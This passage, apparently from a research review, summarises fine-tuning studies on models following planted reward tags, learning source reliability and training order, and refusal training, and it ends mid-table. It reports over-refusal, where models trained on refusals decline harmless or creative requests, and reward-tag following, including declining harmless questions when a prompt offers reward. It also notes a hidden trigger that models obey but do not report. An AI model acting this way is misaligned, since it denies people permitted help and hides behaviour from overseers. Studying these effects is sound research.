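The way they sorted the templates probably exaggerates these gaps. They classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording, and unfamiliar otherwise. A model that fails on a template once will often fail again after a few words change, whatever the reason. They also found that adding templates from other subjects could make models less likely to refuse harmful requests.

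### Planting a cue

An audit may find cues that no model would use. Experimenters can test whether models use a cue by planting it in the training data. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, training Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters with SFT, DPO and another preference method, KTO. In one dataset, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant date. In another, every maths answer lay between 1 and 5. The cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training items.

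Accuracy on ordinary test questions often fell when the pattern was more common, but in some maths settings it rose slightly. SFT gave better results than the preference methods on questions about a document, and worse results in maths. These findings suggest that not every spurious pattern ruins a model. But the tests mostly measured whether the pattern made models worse at the task, and a model can rely on a cue without getting worse.

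Reversing the cue tests reliance on it more directly. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models lost accuracy when the researchers reversed a correlation they had planted in restaurant reviews. Jia and Wu used the same principle in the experiments behind the tagged sum, while keeping every training answer correct.

Jia and Wu fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on 8,000 items from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset about everyday knowledge. The items had the same reward tags as the sum, with the 5 always beside the right option. Control models learned the same task without tags. At test time, they moved the high value to a randomly chosen wrong option. The cue-following rate is how often a model picked that option. Cue-free accuracy is how often it answered correctly when there were no tags.

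| Measure | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue-following after training with "Reward" tags | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cue-following after training with "Florp" tags | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Cue-following in control models | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Average cue-free accuracy of the tag-trained models | 78% | 78% | 72% |

Without tags, the tag-trained models were at most 8.3 points less accurate than the controls, so a developer who tested them that way would have seen little wrong. When a wrong option had the high value, their accuracy was close to zero. They had not lost the knowledge, since in a test on Qwen3 and Gemma, the right option scored highest without the tag and the tagged wrong option scored highest with it on about 80% of items.

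A model trained with the nonsense word "florp" learned to follow the tag just as reliably, and "temperature" also worked. A consistent association with the right answer was therefore enough to make the models dependent on the tag, even without any knowledge of rewards.

### How reliable the tag has to be

Real scores and quality labels are sometimes wrong, so Jia and Wu varied how often the tag marked the right option. They mainly used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which they converted to multiple choice. Cue-following rose steeply once the tag was right about 90% of the time, with an estimated onset of 88% for Llama, 89% for Qwen3 and 94% for Gemma.

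This is a little surprising, because at 90% reliability one training item in ten contradicts the tag, so a model that solved every problem would fit the data better than one that followed the tag. But none of the models could solve every problem. When the tag was right only half the time, the trained models solved 81–87% of the problems without it. Dependence therefore began at about the point where the tag became more accurate than the model's own arithmetic. That may explain the onset, but the experiment did not test it. Jia and Wu suggest simplicity bias as another possible explanation, but did not measure the complexity of either rule.

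The maths models also became worse at maths. When the tag was perfectly reliable in training, their accuracy without a cue fell to 32–41%. A fourth model, Olmo-3-7B, had a similar drop in accuracy, both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. It's unclear why this happened in maths and not in CommonsenseQA, because the two sets of runs also differed in tag format and training settings.

Results on ARC-Challenge, the harder part of the school science set, resembled those on CommonsenseQA. After training with a tag that was always right, Qwen3 followed the tag to wrong answers 94.6% of the time but still scored 86.0% without it. After training with a tag that was right half the time, it followed the tag on 5.3% of items and scored 91.0% without it.

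Tagging as few as about 61 of 6,000 CommonsenseQA items can also have an effect. When the tag was on a wrong option, Gemma answered 47.8% of questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for a model that had seen no tags. Qwen3 scored 49.6%, compared with 66.8%. When 10% of the items had tags, the scores fell to 8.0% for Gemma and 10.4% for Qwen3. These are single runs, and the comparison models answered a larger set of test questions.

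DPO seems to produce the same dependence in a weaker form. The DPO models tended to start explaining themselves and run out of space before answering, so Jia and Wu looked at which option letter the model scored highest as its next token. With a misleading tag, the wrong letter scored highest in 99.0% of cases after SFT, 80.9% after DPO with β = 0.05, and 61.9% with β = 0.1. Without tags, those letters scored highest in 6%, 6% and 14% of cases. Some decline is expected, because a higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point. At β = 0.5 the model scored A highest on every item, which made the test useless. The results also can't show whether a DPO model would follow the tag in a complete answer.

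### What the models learned from the tag

Jia and Wu also tested other tags on a Qwen3 model that had trained only on "Reward" tags, and its learned response evidently extended beyond that exact wording. The model followed misleading star ratings on 91.3% of items, scores out of ten on 97.7%, and "RM score" tags, which imitate a reward model's output, on 86.0%. It also followed the label "Quality: High", which contains no number, on 80.0%.

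The word's meaning also had some influence at test time. When the researchers changed only the word and kept the numbers the same, the same kind of model followed "points" on 96.0% of items, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. A high cost is usually bad, so this order makes sense. But the order varied between models and prompt formats, and in another test Gemma followed "temperature" on 95.3% of items.

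The model could produce these results without any belief about a grader, by following a rule such as "choose the option with the best label" or by having learned that printed labels are accurate. A further test by Jia and Wu makes it less likely that Qwen3 had learned that the grader wants the high-scoring option, correct or not. They put "(Correct answer)" beside the right option and the reward tag beside another. A model with that belief should have kept choosing the option with the reward tag, but Qwen3 did so on only 13.8% of items. Jia and Wu had previously obtained 78.6%, but could not reproduce that figure and withdrew it. Because a tag also marked the correct answer, the test shows which of two tags the model follows, not whether it prefers the truth.

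Another experiment put the reward in the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. During training, the prompt offered a reward of 5 for completing the user's request properly. At test time, it offered the same reward for politely declining a harmless question, such as what colour the sky is. All three models declined every time, while control models never did. This looks more like reward-seeking, but the test prompt is close to an ordinary instruction to refuse, and the training may only have taught the models to follow system prompts more closely.

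Telling a model to ignore the tags did not help much. With that instruction in the test prompt, Qwen3 still followed the misleading tag on 97.0% of items and Gemma on all of them. Jia and Wu tried only one wording, so a better one might work. Adding the instruction to every training item also failed. The tag was still followed more than 99% of the time, which is unsurprising because it still marked the right answer throughout training.

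### How much the training added

The estimated effect of training is very large when measured against the controls, which followed misleading tags on only 12–16% of items, but smaller against a different control. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, with no tagged questions, and that model followed the misleading tag on 59.7% of items. The rate rose to 86.0% when tagged questions made up 5% of the training data.

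An ordinary model could reasonably follow a printed score, since a score beside an answer is usually informative. Training on untagged CommonsenseQA questions may have suppressed this existing tendency in the main controls by teaching them to rely on the question alone. Part of the difference between 12–16% and 97–100% could then reflect what the controls learned, rather than what the tags taught the other models. Testing the original models' written answers would help settle this, but Jia and Wu did not report such a test.

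The setup also limits how far the results apply, since the tags were artificial, the main models had 7–9 billion parameters, and none of the experiments used RL. The main cue-following results held up in repeated training runs, but the tests of the ignore instruction, new score formats and small tagged shares each used a single run. The study also didn't measure how often real training data contains visible scores that predict the answer. It shows that correct labels don't prevent this kind of dependence, but it doesn't show that commercial models have it.

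### Auditing one item

Jia and Wu propose an audit that developers can run on their own data. Suppose a training set contains the question "Where would you put milk to keep it cold?" The options are (A) oven, (B) refrigerator, (C) bookshelf and (D) bathtub. An earlier filtering step has left the label "Quality: High" on the refrigerator and "Quality: Low" on the other options.

The auditor lists everything the model can see that isn't part of the question. Here that includes the quality labels and the order and length of the options.

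An auditor can measure how well each field predicts the answer. Suppose that, in 1,000 such items, the option labelled "High" is right 960 times, the longest option 410 times and option B 260 times. Guessing would be right about 250 times. The label is the most urgent field to test, the length is also worth checking, and the position can wait. The auditor could also train a small model on the items without their questions, much as Brown and colleagues trained one without images, to find patterns that nobody thought to list.

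**Move or remove the field.** The auditor changes the label and leaves the question, options and right answer alone.

| Where "High" appears | Answer from knowledge | Answer from the label |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, as in training | B | B |
| Nowhere, with all labels removed | B | No label to follow |
| Bookshelf | B | C |
| All four options | B | No single option to follow |

Only the bookshelf version separates the two rules directly. The version without labels shows whether the model can still do the task. Labelling all four options "High" checks whether the mere presence of labels disrupts the model's performance. In Jia and Wu's version of that check, Qwen3 and Llama still scored 80% and 74%, but Gemma fell to 37%.

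One item proves little, so the auditor runs the same versions of several hundred new items. Suppose the model answers 234 of 300 items correctly without labels, a cue-free accuracy of 78%. When the label moves to a wrong option, the model picks that option on 270 items, a cue-following rate of 90%. The auditor then compares this rate with that of a model trained without the labels and, given the Alpaca result, that of the model before any of this training. With 300 items, the margin of error is at most about 6 percentage points, but differences between training runs can be much larger. When Jia and Wu tested Llama with a "Cost" tag, the cue-following rate had a standard deviation of 19 points across runs.

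Similar tests exist for image models. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) describes benchmarks that prompt a model to outline an object after it has been edited out of the picture, and models often outline something anyway.

If the audit finds dependence, the obvious repairs are to delete the field or make it less predictive. Jia and Wu recommend testing either repair in the actual training process. Such repairs can have drawbacks. When Brown and colleagues removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions to reduce its text patterns, a fine-tuned model's score without the videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, but its score with the videos also fell, from 57.1 to 48.7.

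The audit can miss a factor that no visible field records, such as a political slant running through a set of financial advice. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a method for finding some of these factors in the weights of a fine-tuned model, proves that it works under certain assumptions, and validates it on politically slanted financial advice, insecure code, and bad medical advice. An auditor also can't move a cue that never appears in the input. If a grader gives long answers higher scores and no prompt mentions it, there is no field to edit, so an experimenter has to change the grader instead.

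## Fine-tuning experiments on source reliability and training order

A dataset can imply things that none of its items state. For example, a reader who saw enough pages from two websites could work out that one is usually right and the other usually wrong, even if no document says so. An auditor who checks items field by field would miss this. To find out whether models learn such facts, researchers plant them in fine-tuning data and then test for them.

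### The unnamed city

Out-of-context reasoning means using information from training to answer a prompt that doesn't contain it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) studied a demanding form of it, in which the model has to infer a fact from many separate training items. In one task, they replaced the names of five large cities with labels, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 only on distances and compass directions between these cities and known ones.

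One training item gives the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km, which places the city on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city usually narrows the location to two points, and a third distance determines which is correct. The result is only approximate because the researchers added noise to the distances. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't simply learn that City 50337 is close to Brussels.

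The researchers trained ten models on about 5,000 items per hidden city, then asked kinds of questions that weren't in the training data. The models correctly named the city a label stood for 56% of the time on average, and gave 57% probability to the right local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They did this without writing out any reasoning. They also beat a baseline that measured how often they gave the same answers for the wrong labels, so they weren't just naming famous cities at random.

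The models had therefore inferred a fact that they could both use and report. They probably did so during training, because GPT-3.5 essentially failed the task when Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of the same items in its prompt. However, that test did not allow written reasoning either.

Other tasks gave weaker results. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time. The models were often wrong about the exact bias, but the probabilities they gave were enough to tell which coin 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models had seen. When the data came from a mixture of two unnamed functions, the models identified the pair better than chance but poorly. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers ran on both.

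The term "reasoning" may overstate what happens in these experiments. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran similar tasks on Gemma 3 12B in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, and found that a LoRA adapter often does little more than add one fixed vector to the model's activations. In the city task, they could replace the adapter with a single trained vector, added wherever the label appeared. They hypothesize that the model already represents Tokyo in a form that many of its abilities draw on, and that training finds a vector that makes the label work like the name. This would explain why a model trained on distances can answer questions about food. But the vectors had little similarity to the difference between the model's activations for the real name and for the label, and they varied between runs.

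Wang and colleagues also found that putting adapters on every layer of the model produced almost no out-of-context reasoning in the city and function tasks, while putting one on a single well-chosen layer often worked, perhaps because it overfitted less. Whether a model can report a fact may therefore depend on where the adapters are placed as well as on the data. In another task, they trained models to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The models followed the trigger almost perfectly on new examples but mostly failed to report that they had one.

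Other models can describe what they have learned. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* recounts that models fine-tuned on insecure code could say that they wrote insecure code. The same tendency can also produce errors. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models and concluded that models draw implications from concepts that occur together, whether or not the concepts are related, which leads to valid inferences in some cases and hallucinations in others.

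### Two meaningless tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2024) tested whether a model can learn how reliable its sources are, and whether this changes what it later learns from them. They call the effect implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because earlier training changes how the model learns from new data, and implicit because nobody designed the training to do this.

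The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias. Some training items were definitions, each made up of a tag, an alias and a name. The tag was one of two random six-character strings, written here as A and B. Other items were questions and answers about the aliases. The researchers fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, in two stages.

| Stage | Definition | Question and answer in training |
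|---|---|---|
| 1 | A xyz Cleopatra | What did xyz do? Queen |
| 1 | B abc Socrates | Where did abc live? UK |
| 2 | A bgn Darwin | None |
| 2 | B qwe Curie | None |

In the first stage, definitions with tag A always fit the answers, and definitions with tag B never do. Learning that xyz is Cleopatra helps a model predict "Queen", but learning that abc is Socrates makes its predictions worse. The definitions and questions are separate training items, and none of them describes a tag as reliable. The second stage contains only new definitions of new people. The researchers then ask questions about the new aliases and count an answer as correct if it fits the person in the definition. A model that treats the tags alike should do equally well on aliases defined with either tag.

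The models did better on aliases defined with tag A. Krasheninnikov and colleagues describe the differences, averaged over 20 runs with fresh tags, aliases and groups of people, as small but significant. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias, although accuracy was lower overall. Training loss was almost identical for both kinds of definition, so the models had apparently memorised them equally well but relied more on the tag A definitions when answering, although nothing in the second stage rewarded them for doing so.

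This is good evidence that the model uses information about reliability, since only the first stage gave the tags different roles. The strength of the effect also depended on how consistent the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the models ignored it. When the tags were 95% consistent, the models absorbed tag A definitions more than tag B definitions, even when the tag A definitions contradicted the training answers and the tag B definitions fitted them. In these cases, the tags' overall reliability outweighed the evidence about the particular alias.

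One result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models learned to trust tag A. When the second stage also included definitions with a new, third tag, the models named the people behind those aliases more often than the people behind aliases with tag A. Perhaps the first stage mainly taught the models to discount tag B, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they are unsure how to explain the result. When they trained on both stages' data at once, the models named the people behind tag A aliases more often than those behind aliases with the third tag.

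### Model size, batch size and mechanism

Among the Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with size, perhaps partly because a model can detect a bad definition only if it has learned enough about the person, such as that Socrates did not live in the UK. The effect also appeared in the larger GPT-Neo models and in Llama 2 7B. In T5-3B, which has a different architecture, the results were weak and hard to interpret. But the effect did appear in an image classifier and, weakly, in a tiny language model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so it doesn't require pretraining on text.

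Batch size is the number of items that training averages over before each weight update. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it nearly disappeared when one batch held almost the whole dataset. This fits the researchers' first proposed mechanism, gradient alignment. An item's gradient gives the direction in which training would change the weights to fit that item better. If the gradient for "A bgn Darwin" points in nearly the same direction as the gradient for a correct answer about bgn, learning the definition also improves the answer. Small batches are known to favour weights at which different items' gradients point in similar directions, and the first stage could produce this alignment for tag A in particular.

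Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured these gradients before the second stage. As expected, the gradients for definitions and answers were better aligned with each other, by cosine similarity, when tag A was used. The distance between the gradients, another measure of alignment, did not show the expected difference, so the evidence is incomplete. Large batches also made the models worse at everything, so the effect may have disappeared for another reason.

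The other proposal is selective retrieval, in which the model stores both kinds of definition but learns to look up only the reliable ones. To test one version of this, the researchers trained linear probes on the model's activations as it read a question about an alias, to predict which tag the definition had carried. The probes succeeded when the alias came first in the definition but failed when the order was tag, alias, name. The tag still influenced what the models learned with that order, which probing alone would have missed. It therefore seems unlikely that the model recalls the tag when it answers and then decides whether to trust the definition.

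The idea that the tags simply came to mean "is" and "is not" doesn't fully explain the result. When the researchers used those actual words as tags in the second stage, with no first stage, the models absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" definitions when asked for a name, but not when asked about attributes such as the person's country. The random tags had produced a gap on both kinds of question.

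### Reliable does not have to mean true

A language model has a reason to track whether a text is truthful, because this helps it to predict the next claim. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out the benefit for a simple case. Each training text contains two claims, which are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both random. If the model knows the true facts and there are very many possible false ones, recognising which kind of text it is reading saves this many bits on the second claim:

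H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂ (1 − ρ)

The saving is one bit when half the texts are true, 0.72 bits when 80% are, and 0.08 bits when 99% are. A small model trained on such texts first memorised the facts and later developed activations that separated true from false. False claims also cluster slightly in real text. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as expected by chance.

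In this toy world, the "true" answer is the one that appears most often with a given subject. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) instead trained models from scratch on maths problems that appeared equally often with right and wrong solutions. A model that merely reproduced those frequencies would give the right solution 50% of the probability, measured against all the errors his generator could produce. When the errors were unpredictable, models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters gave it about 55–57%. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, they gave it 49–51%, except that one rule of a different design lost some probability to the right answer.

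A source that is consistently wrong may therefore look as reliable as an accurate one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues similarly worry that widespread conspiracy theories could seem to confirm one another and so make their sources look trustworthy. In their experiment, "reliable" meant only that a tag's definitions agreed with the other training items.

The fine-tuning experiments used toy datasets, so the effect may differ in ordinary pretraining. Some developers put source labels on pretraining documents. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* reports an experiment with scrambled web addresses, which indicated that the labels help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, while explicit quality scores made no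 noticeable difference. Both experiments measured how fast models learned and did not test whether they believed some sources more than others. But *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that the labels made models worse at inferring hidden structure from short prompts.

A model may also know which source is reliable and fail to act on that knowledge. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes a benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes misjudging a source from failing to use a correct judgement. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), models had to summarise material from two sources while ignoring the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters, the unreliable one still influenced 43% of summaries by Llama 3.3 70B, 29% by GPT-4o and 24% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both sources were in the prompt, so the test doesn't measure how much models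 absorb from each source in training.

### Traces of training order

Models also see training data in a particular order, which the examples themselves need not mention. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets one after another, with five passes through each. The datasets had the same kinds of questions about famous people under random aliases, and differed only in which people they covered. After the sixth stage, the researchers asked the model a new kind of question about each alias, such as what it stood for, and recorded its activations just before it answered. They then averaged the activations for each dataset to get six centroids.

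In a suitable two-dimensional projection, the six centroids lay close to a straight line in the order of training. This is partly because the researchers based the horizontal axis on the difference between the first and last centroids. That choice doesn't determine the order of the middle four, however, and an axis based only on the fifth and sixth stages also ordered all six correctly. The lines from four separate runs were roughly parallel, including two runs that weren't used to choose the axis. The straightness depends on the projection, and a different one showed a slight curve.

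Averages can line up even when individual aliases overlap too much to tell apart, so the researchers trained probes to predict an alias's stage and tested them on aliases not used in training. The probes distinguished the first stage from the last with just over 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%. They were less accurate on neighbouring stages. When the aliases were phrases such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy for the first and last stages was about 80%.

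To test whether the model could access this information, the researchers took a model fine-tuned on only two datasets and trained it further to report which one an alias came from. It was right for 79.8% of new aliases, again compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore be trained to report this information, but the experiment doesn't show that an ordinary model could report it when asked.

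The researchers also tested several simpler explanations. For some of these, they discarded examples until early and late aliases had matching distributions on several statistics, then trained new probes and compared them with probes trained on random samples of the same size.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in the probing method | Mix all the datasets from the start, use a model with no fine-tuning, or shuffle the labels | Accuracy fell to 50% |
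| Recent aliases produce larger or differently distributed activations | Balance six activation statistics | Extra loss of accuracy at 2 or 3 of the last 10 token positions |
| The model is more confident about recent aliases | Balance seven statistics of its output scores | Extra loss at two positions |
| The model's longer continuations differ | Balance the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations | A loss of several points at most positions |
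| The model saw the same items repeatedly | Train for one pass on unique items | Accuracy did not change |

None of these explanations accounts for most of the signal, and it is still unclear what it represents. When the researchers retrained the model on an earlier dataset, that dataset's centroid moved to the most recent end of the line, which suggests the line tracks the latest exposure. But training on one dataset for 15 passes instead of five also moved its centroid further in that direction. After 30 more passes on all six datasets mixed together, probes could still tell the first from the last with 60–63% accuracy, although the model had seen all of them equally recently. The line might partly reflect how firmly the model has learned about each alias, though the confidence tests are evidence against a simple version of that idea.

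The model encoded the training stage of individual items much more weakly. When both stages covered the same people with different questions, probes identified which stage had contained a particular question with only about 60% accuracy, and this signal disappeared after mixed training.

The main result also held for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and for Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA, where probes reached about 85% accuracy. All of these models had already been pretrained, and the parallel lines suggest that the direction may have existed before fine-tuning began. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger do not claim that models use this direction when they answer ordinary questions. Researchers could test this by shifting a model's activations along the direction and checking whether its answers change. The result would matter for synthetic document fine-tuning, because a model that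 could distinguish its recent beliefs from older ones might be able to identify those that developers had implanted.

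## Fine-tuning experiments on refusals and "I don't know" answers

Developers who add refusals to training data must choose which questions get them, and a model can learn from that choice. If a company answers every training question about prescription drugs with a refusal, its model might learn to treat its knowledge of drugs as unreliable, to treat the subject as forbidden, or only to react to certain words, such as "dose".

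These lessons lead to different behaviour later. A model that doubts its own knowledge might hedge whenever a drug comes up. One that has inferred a prohibition might extend it to other subjects the company would plausibly avoid, such as surgery. A model that reacts to wording might refuse to say what dose of fertiliser tomatoes need.

### The fallback on unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed a mechanism that explains many of the later results. A pretrained model already has useful associations for familiar questions, so it learns their answers easily in fine-tuning. It lacks such associations for unfamiliar questions, but it can still lower its loss by learning what kind of response they usually get. The best response of this sort ignores the question entirely:

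P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σᵢ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum covers the unfamiliar training examples, sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i, and L is the loss. Kang and colleagues call P_unf an intelligent "blind guess" and hypothesise that a fine-tuned model falls back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

Suppose a training set has 100 trivia questions, 60 of them familiar to the model and 40 unfamiliar. Developers could label them in three ways.

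| Labels | Expected response to a new unfamiliar question | Expected response to a new familiar question |
|---|---|---|
| True answers to all 100 | A plausible invented answer | The right answer |
| True answers to the 60 familiar questions, "I don't know" for the other 40 | "I don't know" | The right answer |
| "I don't know" for 40 questions picked at random (about 24 familiar and 16 unfamiliar), true answers to the rest | "I don't know" 40% of the time, otherwise an invented answer | "I don't know" 40% of the time, otherwise the right answer |

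The last two datasets contain the same number of "I don't know" labels, but familiarity predicts which questions have them in only one dataset. A model that gives every question a 40% chance of "I don't know", regardless of familiarity, has a loss of −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6), or about 0.67 nats per question, on the choice between answering and declining. That is about 67 nats over the whole set. Using familiarity can reduce this loss to zero if the labels follow it, but doesn't help if the labels are random.

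Kang and colleagues compared similar labellings by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the trivia dataset TriviaQA. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. The model trained on true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. The model trained with "I don't know" labels on unfamiliar questions instead said "I don't know" more often as familiarity fell. A third model was trained with the same number of these labels spread across familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its responses did not vary with familiarity.

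The fallback can be a response other than "I don't know". In a multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were split evenly between B and C. On new unfamiliar questions, the model's predictions moved towards the same split. "I don't know" may likewise be just the response the model learned to give to unfamiliar questions, whether or not it has any representation of what it knows.

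The same pattern appeared in RL and in reward models. In RL, the fallback depended on how the reward treated wrong answers and abstentions. A reward model whose unfamiliar training examples were all correct answers learned to give high scores to unfamiliar answers, including false ones. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model on answers sampled from its own base model, which tend to be wrong when the subject is unfamiliar. A model trained with this reward model wrote short biographies in which 64% of the facts were true, compared with 53% for a standard reward model and 47% for SFT alone.

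These experiments used one small model, and the mechanism is clearest for questions that are entirely unfamiliar to the model. Kang and colleagues leave open what happens with the many real questions that are partly familiar.

### Training models to admit ignorance

Researchers were already choosing labels based on which questions a model could answer before Kang and colleagues published their explanation. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained model answer every training question and compared its answers with the answer key. They added "I am sure" to the questions it got right and "I am unsure" to the others, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They argued that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess.

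The researchers also called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over to new tasks, but the evidence was mixed. They trained models on half of the subject areas in a factual dataset, tested them on the other half, and measured how well each model's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones. The 13-billion-parameter model scored higher after refusal training than after ordinary fine-tuning (77.3 versus 64.1), but the 7-billion-parameter model scored lower (74.6 versus 78.1).

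Whether refusal training carries over may depend on why the model is wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of factual error. A model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because it has learned a strong link between Obama and that city. If asked where an obscure person was born, it might name a city it hasn't linked to that person. To tell these errors apart in Llama-3-8B, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its prediction changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers also fall below the average.

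Cheang and colleagues then trained the model to refuse 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On new questions, it refused 82% of those it had previously answered with unassociated errors, but only 28% of those with associated errors and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. The training did not teach it to distinguish associated errors from correct answers. When they instead trained the model to refuse questions on which it had made associated errors, it refused only 33% of new questions of that kind.

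This fits the fallback mechanism, because a well-known person can be familiar to the model even when its answer is wrong. Associated errors made up 14% of responses about the most popular subjects and 1% about the least popular. Refusal training may therefore miss many errors on the subjects people ask about most, although unassociated errors were more common for those subjects, at 34%. The model seems to have learned to refuse when it recalls little about a subject, which is a narrower skill than detecting false answers.

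A refusal rate can't show whether a model refuses the questions it would get wrong. In the example with 100 trivia questions, the models trained on targeted and random "I don't know" labels would decline equally often. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong, so it would be high for the model trained on targeted labels and about zero for the other. The researchers estimated it by letting a model decline questions and then making it answer the ones it had declined.

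Pan and colleagues tested 16 models on five datasets. Prompts that asked for more or less caution strongly affected how often models refused, but had little effect on the index. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the differences between models, and the best predictor was the model's family. Claude models had the highest scores, while the Gemini, GPT-4.1 and GLM-4.5 models scored lower than their accuracy would suggest. Pan and colleagues attribute this to differences in training data and methods. That seems likely, but they compared finished models and did not vary the training.

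### Refusals and the answers around them

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, did vary the training. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into individual claims and checks whether the base model already knows them. For each claim that requires knowledge, another model writes five questions, and the base model answers each one twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and at most two get a contradicting one. The other model then removes the unknown claims and rewrites the answer, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

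After fine-tuning on 3,468 prompts treated in this way, Qwen3-4B-Base declined 252 times when asked for biographies of 500 people, compared with four times after ordinary fine-tuning. In the biographies it did write, the share of claims supported by the evidence rose from 36% to 56%. But the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

The model also refused more questions it should have answered. One test replaced nouns in real questions with invented concepts. The model refused 79% of these unanswerable questions, up from 51% with ordinary fine-tuning. Its precision implies it refused about 47% of the answerable questions, up from 24%. On a test with made-up terms, correct refusals rose from 44% to 66% and incorrect refusals from about 12% to 27%.

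The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of the refused prompts asked for creative writing. This may be a side effect of the method, which counts knowledge of a literary form, such as the structure of a haiku, as a claim the base model has to know. Some of the refusals in the training data may therefore have been responses to writing tasks.

Becker and colleagues then kept the same 302 refusals and changed only the other 1,777 answers. When every knowledge-dependent claim in those answers was known to the base model, the fine-tuned model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half of the claims were unknown, it declined 13, and when all were unknown, it declined four. The effect of the refusals therefore depended heavily on the other answers, as the fallback mechanism predicts, because once ordinary answers also contain unfamiliar claims,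 unfamiliarity no longer reliably signals a refusal. The answers also averaged 16.5 claims in the first version and 12.6 in the last, which may account for part of the difference.

### Wording that triggers safety refusals

Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, many of which the models could answer. The main side effect is over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

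Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced some of this to the harmless parts of harmful training requests. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from such requests while keeping the rest, so a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a question about retrieving documents legally and securely. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After fine-tuning on refusals alone, it refused all of them. This result is weak evidence about the effect of wording, since a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

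When Xue and colleagues added ordinary instructions with helpful answers to the training data, the model still refused 71% of the harmless versions. The rate fell to 45% as they rephrased these requests to be less like the originals. The versions least like the originals also left out some of the people, objects and actions, so the model may have been reacting to the subject as well as the words.

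The choice of ordinary instructions made a large difference. The model refused 96% of school maths problems when the training mix included about 22,000 general instructions, but only 1% when it instead included 248 harmless requests built from the harmful ones. Those 248 examples showed the model that it could also answer requests with the same subjects and phrases. However, it became slightly less reliable at refusing harmful requests, with its failure rate in one test rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

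In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed only the wording of the refusals in the training data, not the requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions. The usual response to a harmful request began with a stock apology and then explained the risk. They moved, varied or removed the apology, then tested the models on harmful requests and on safe ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon.

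| Response to harmful requests in training | Safe requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
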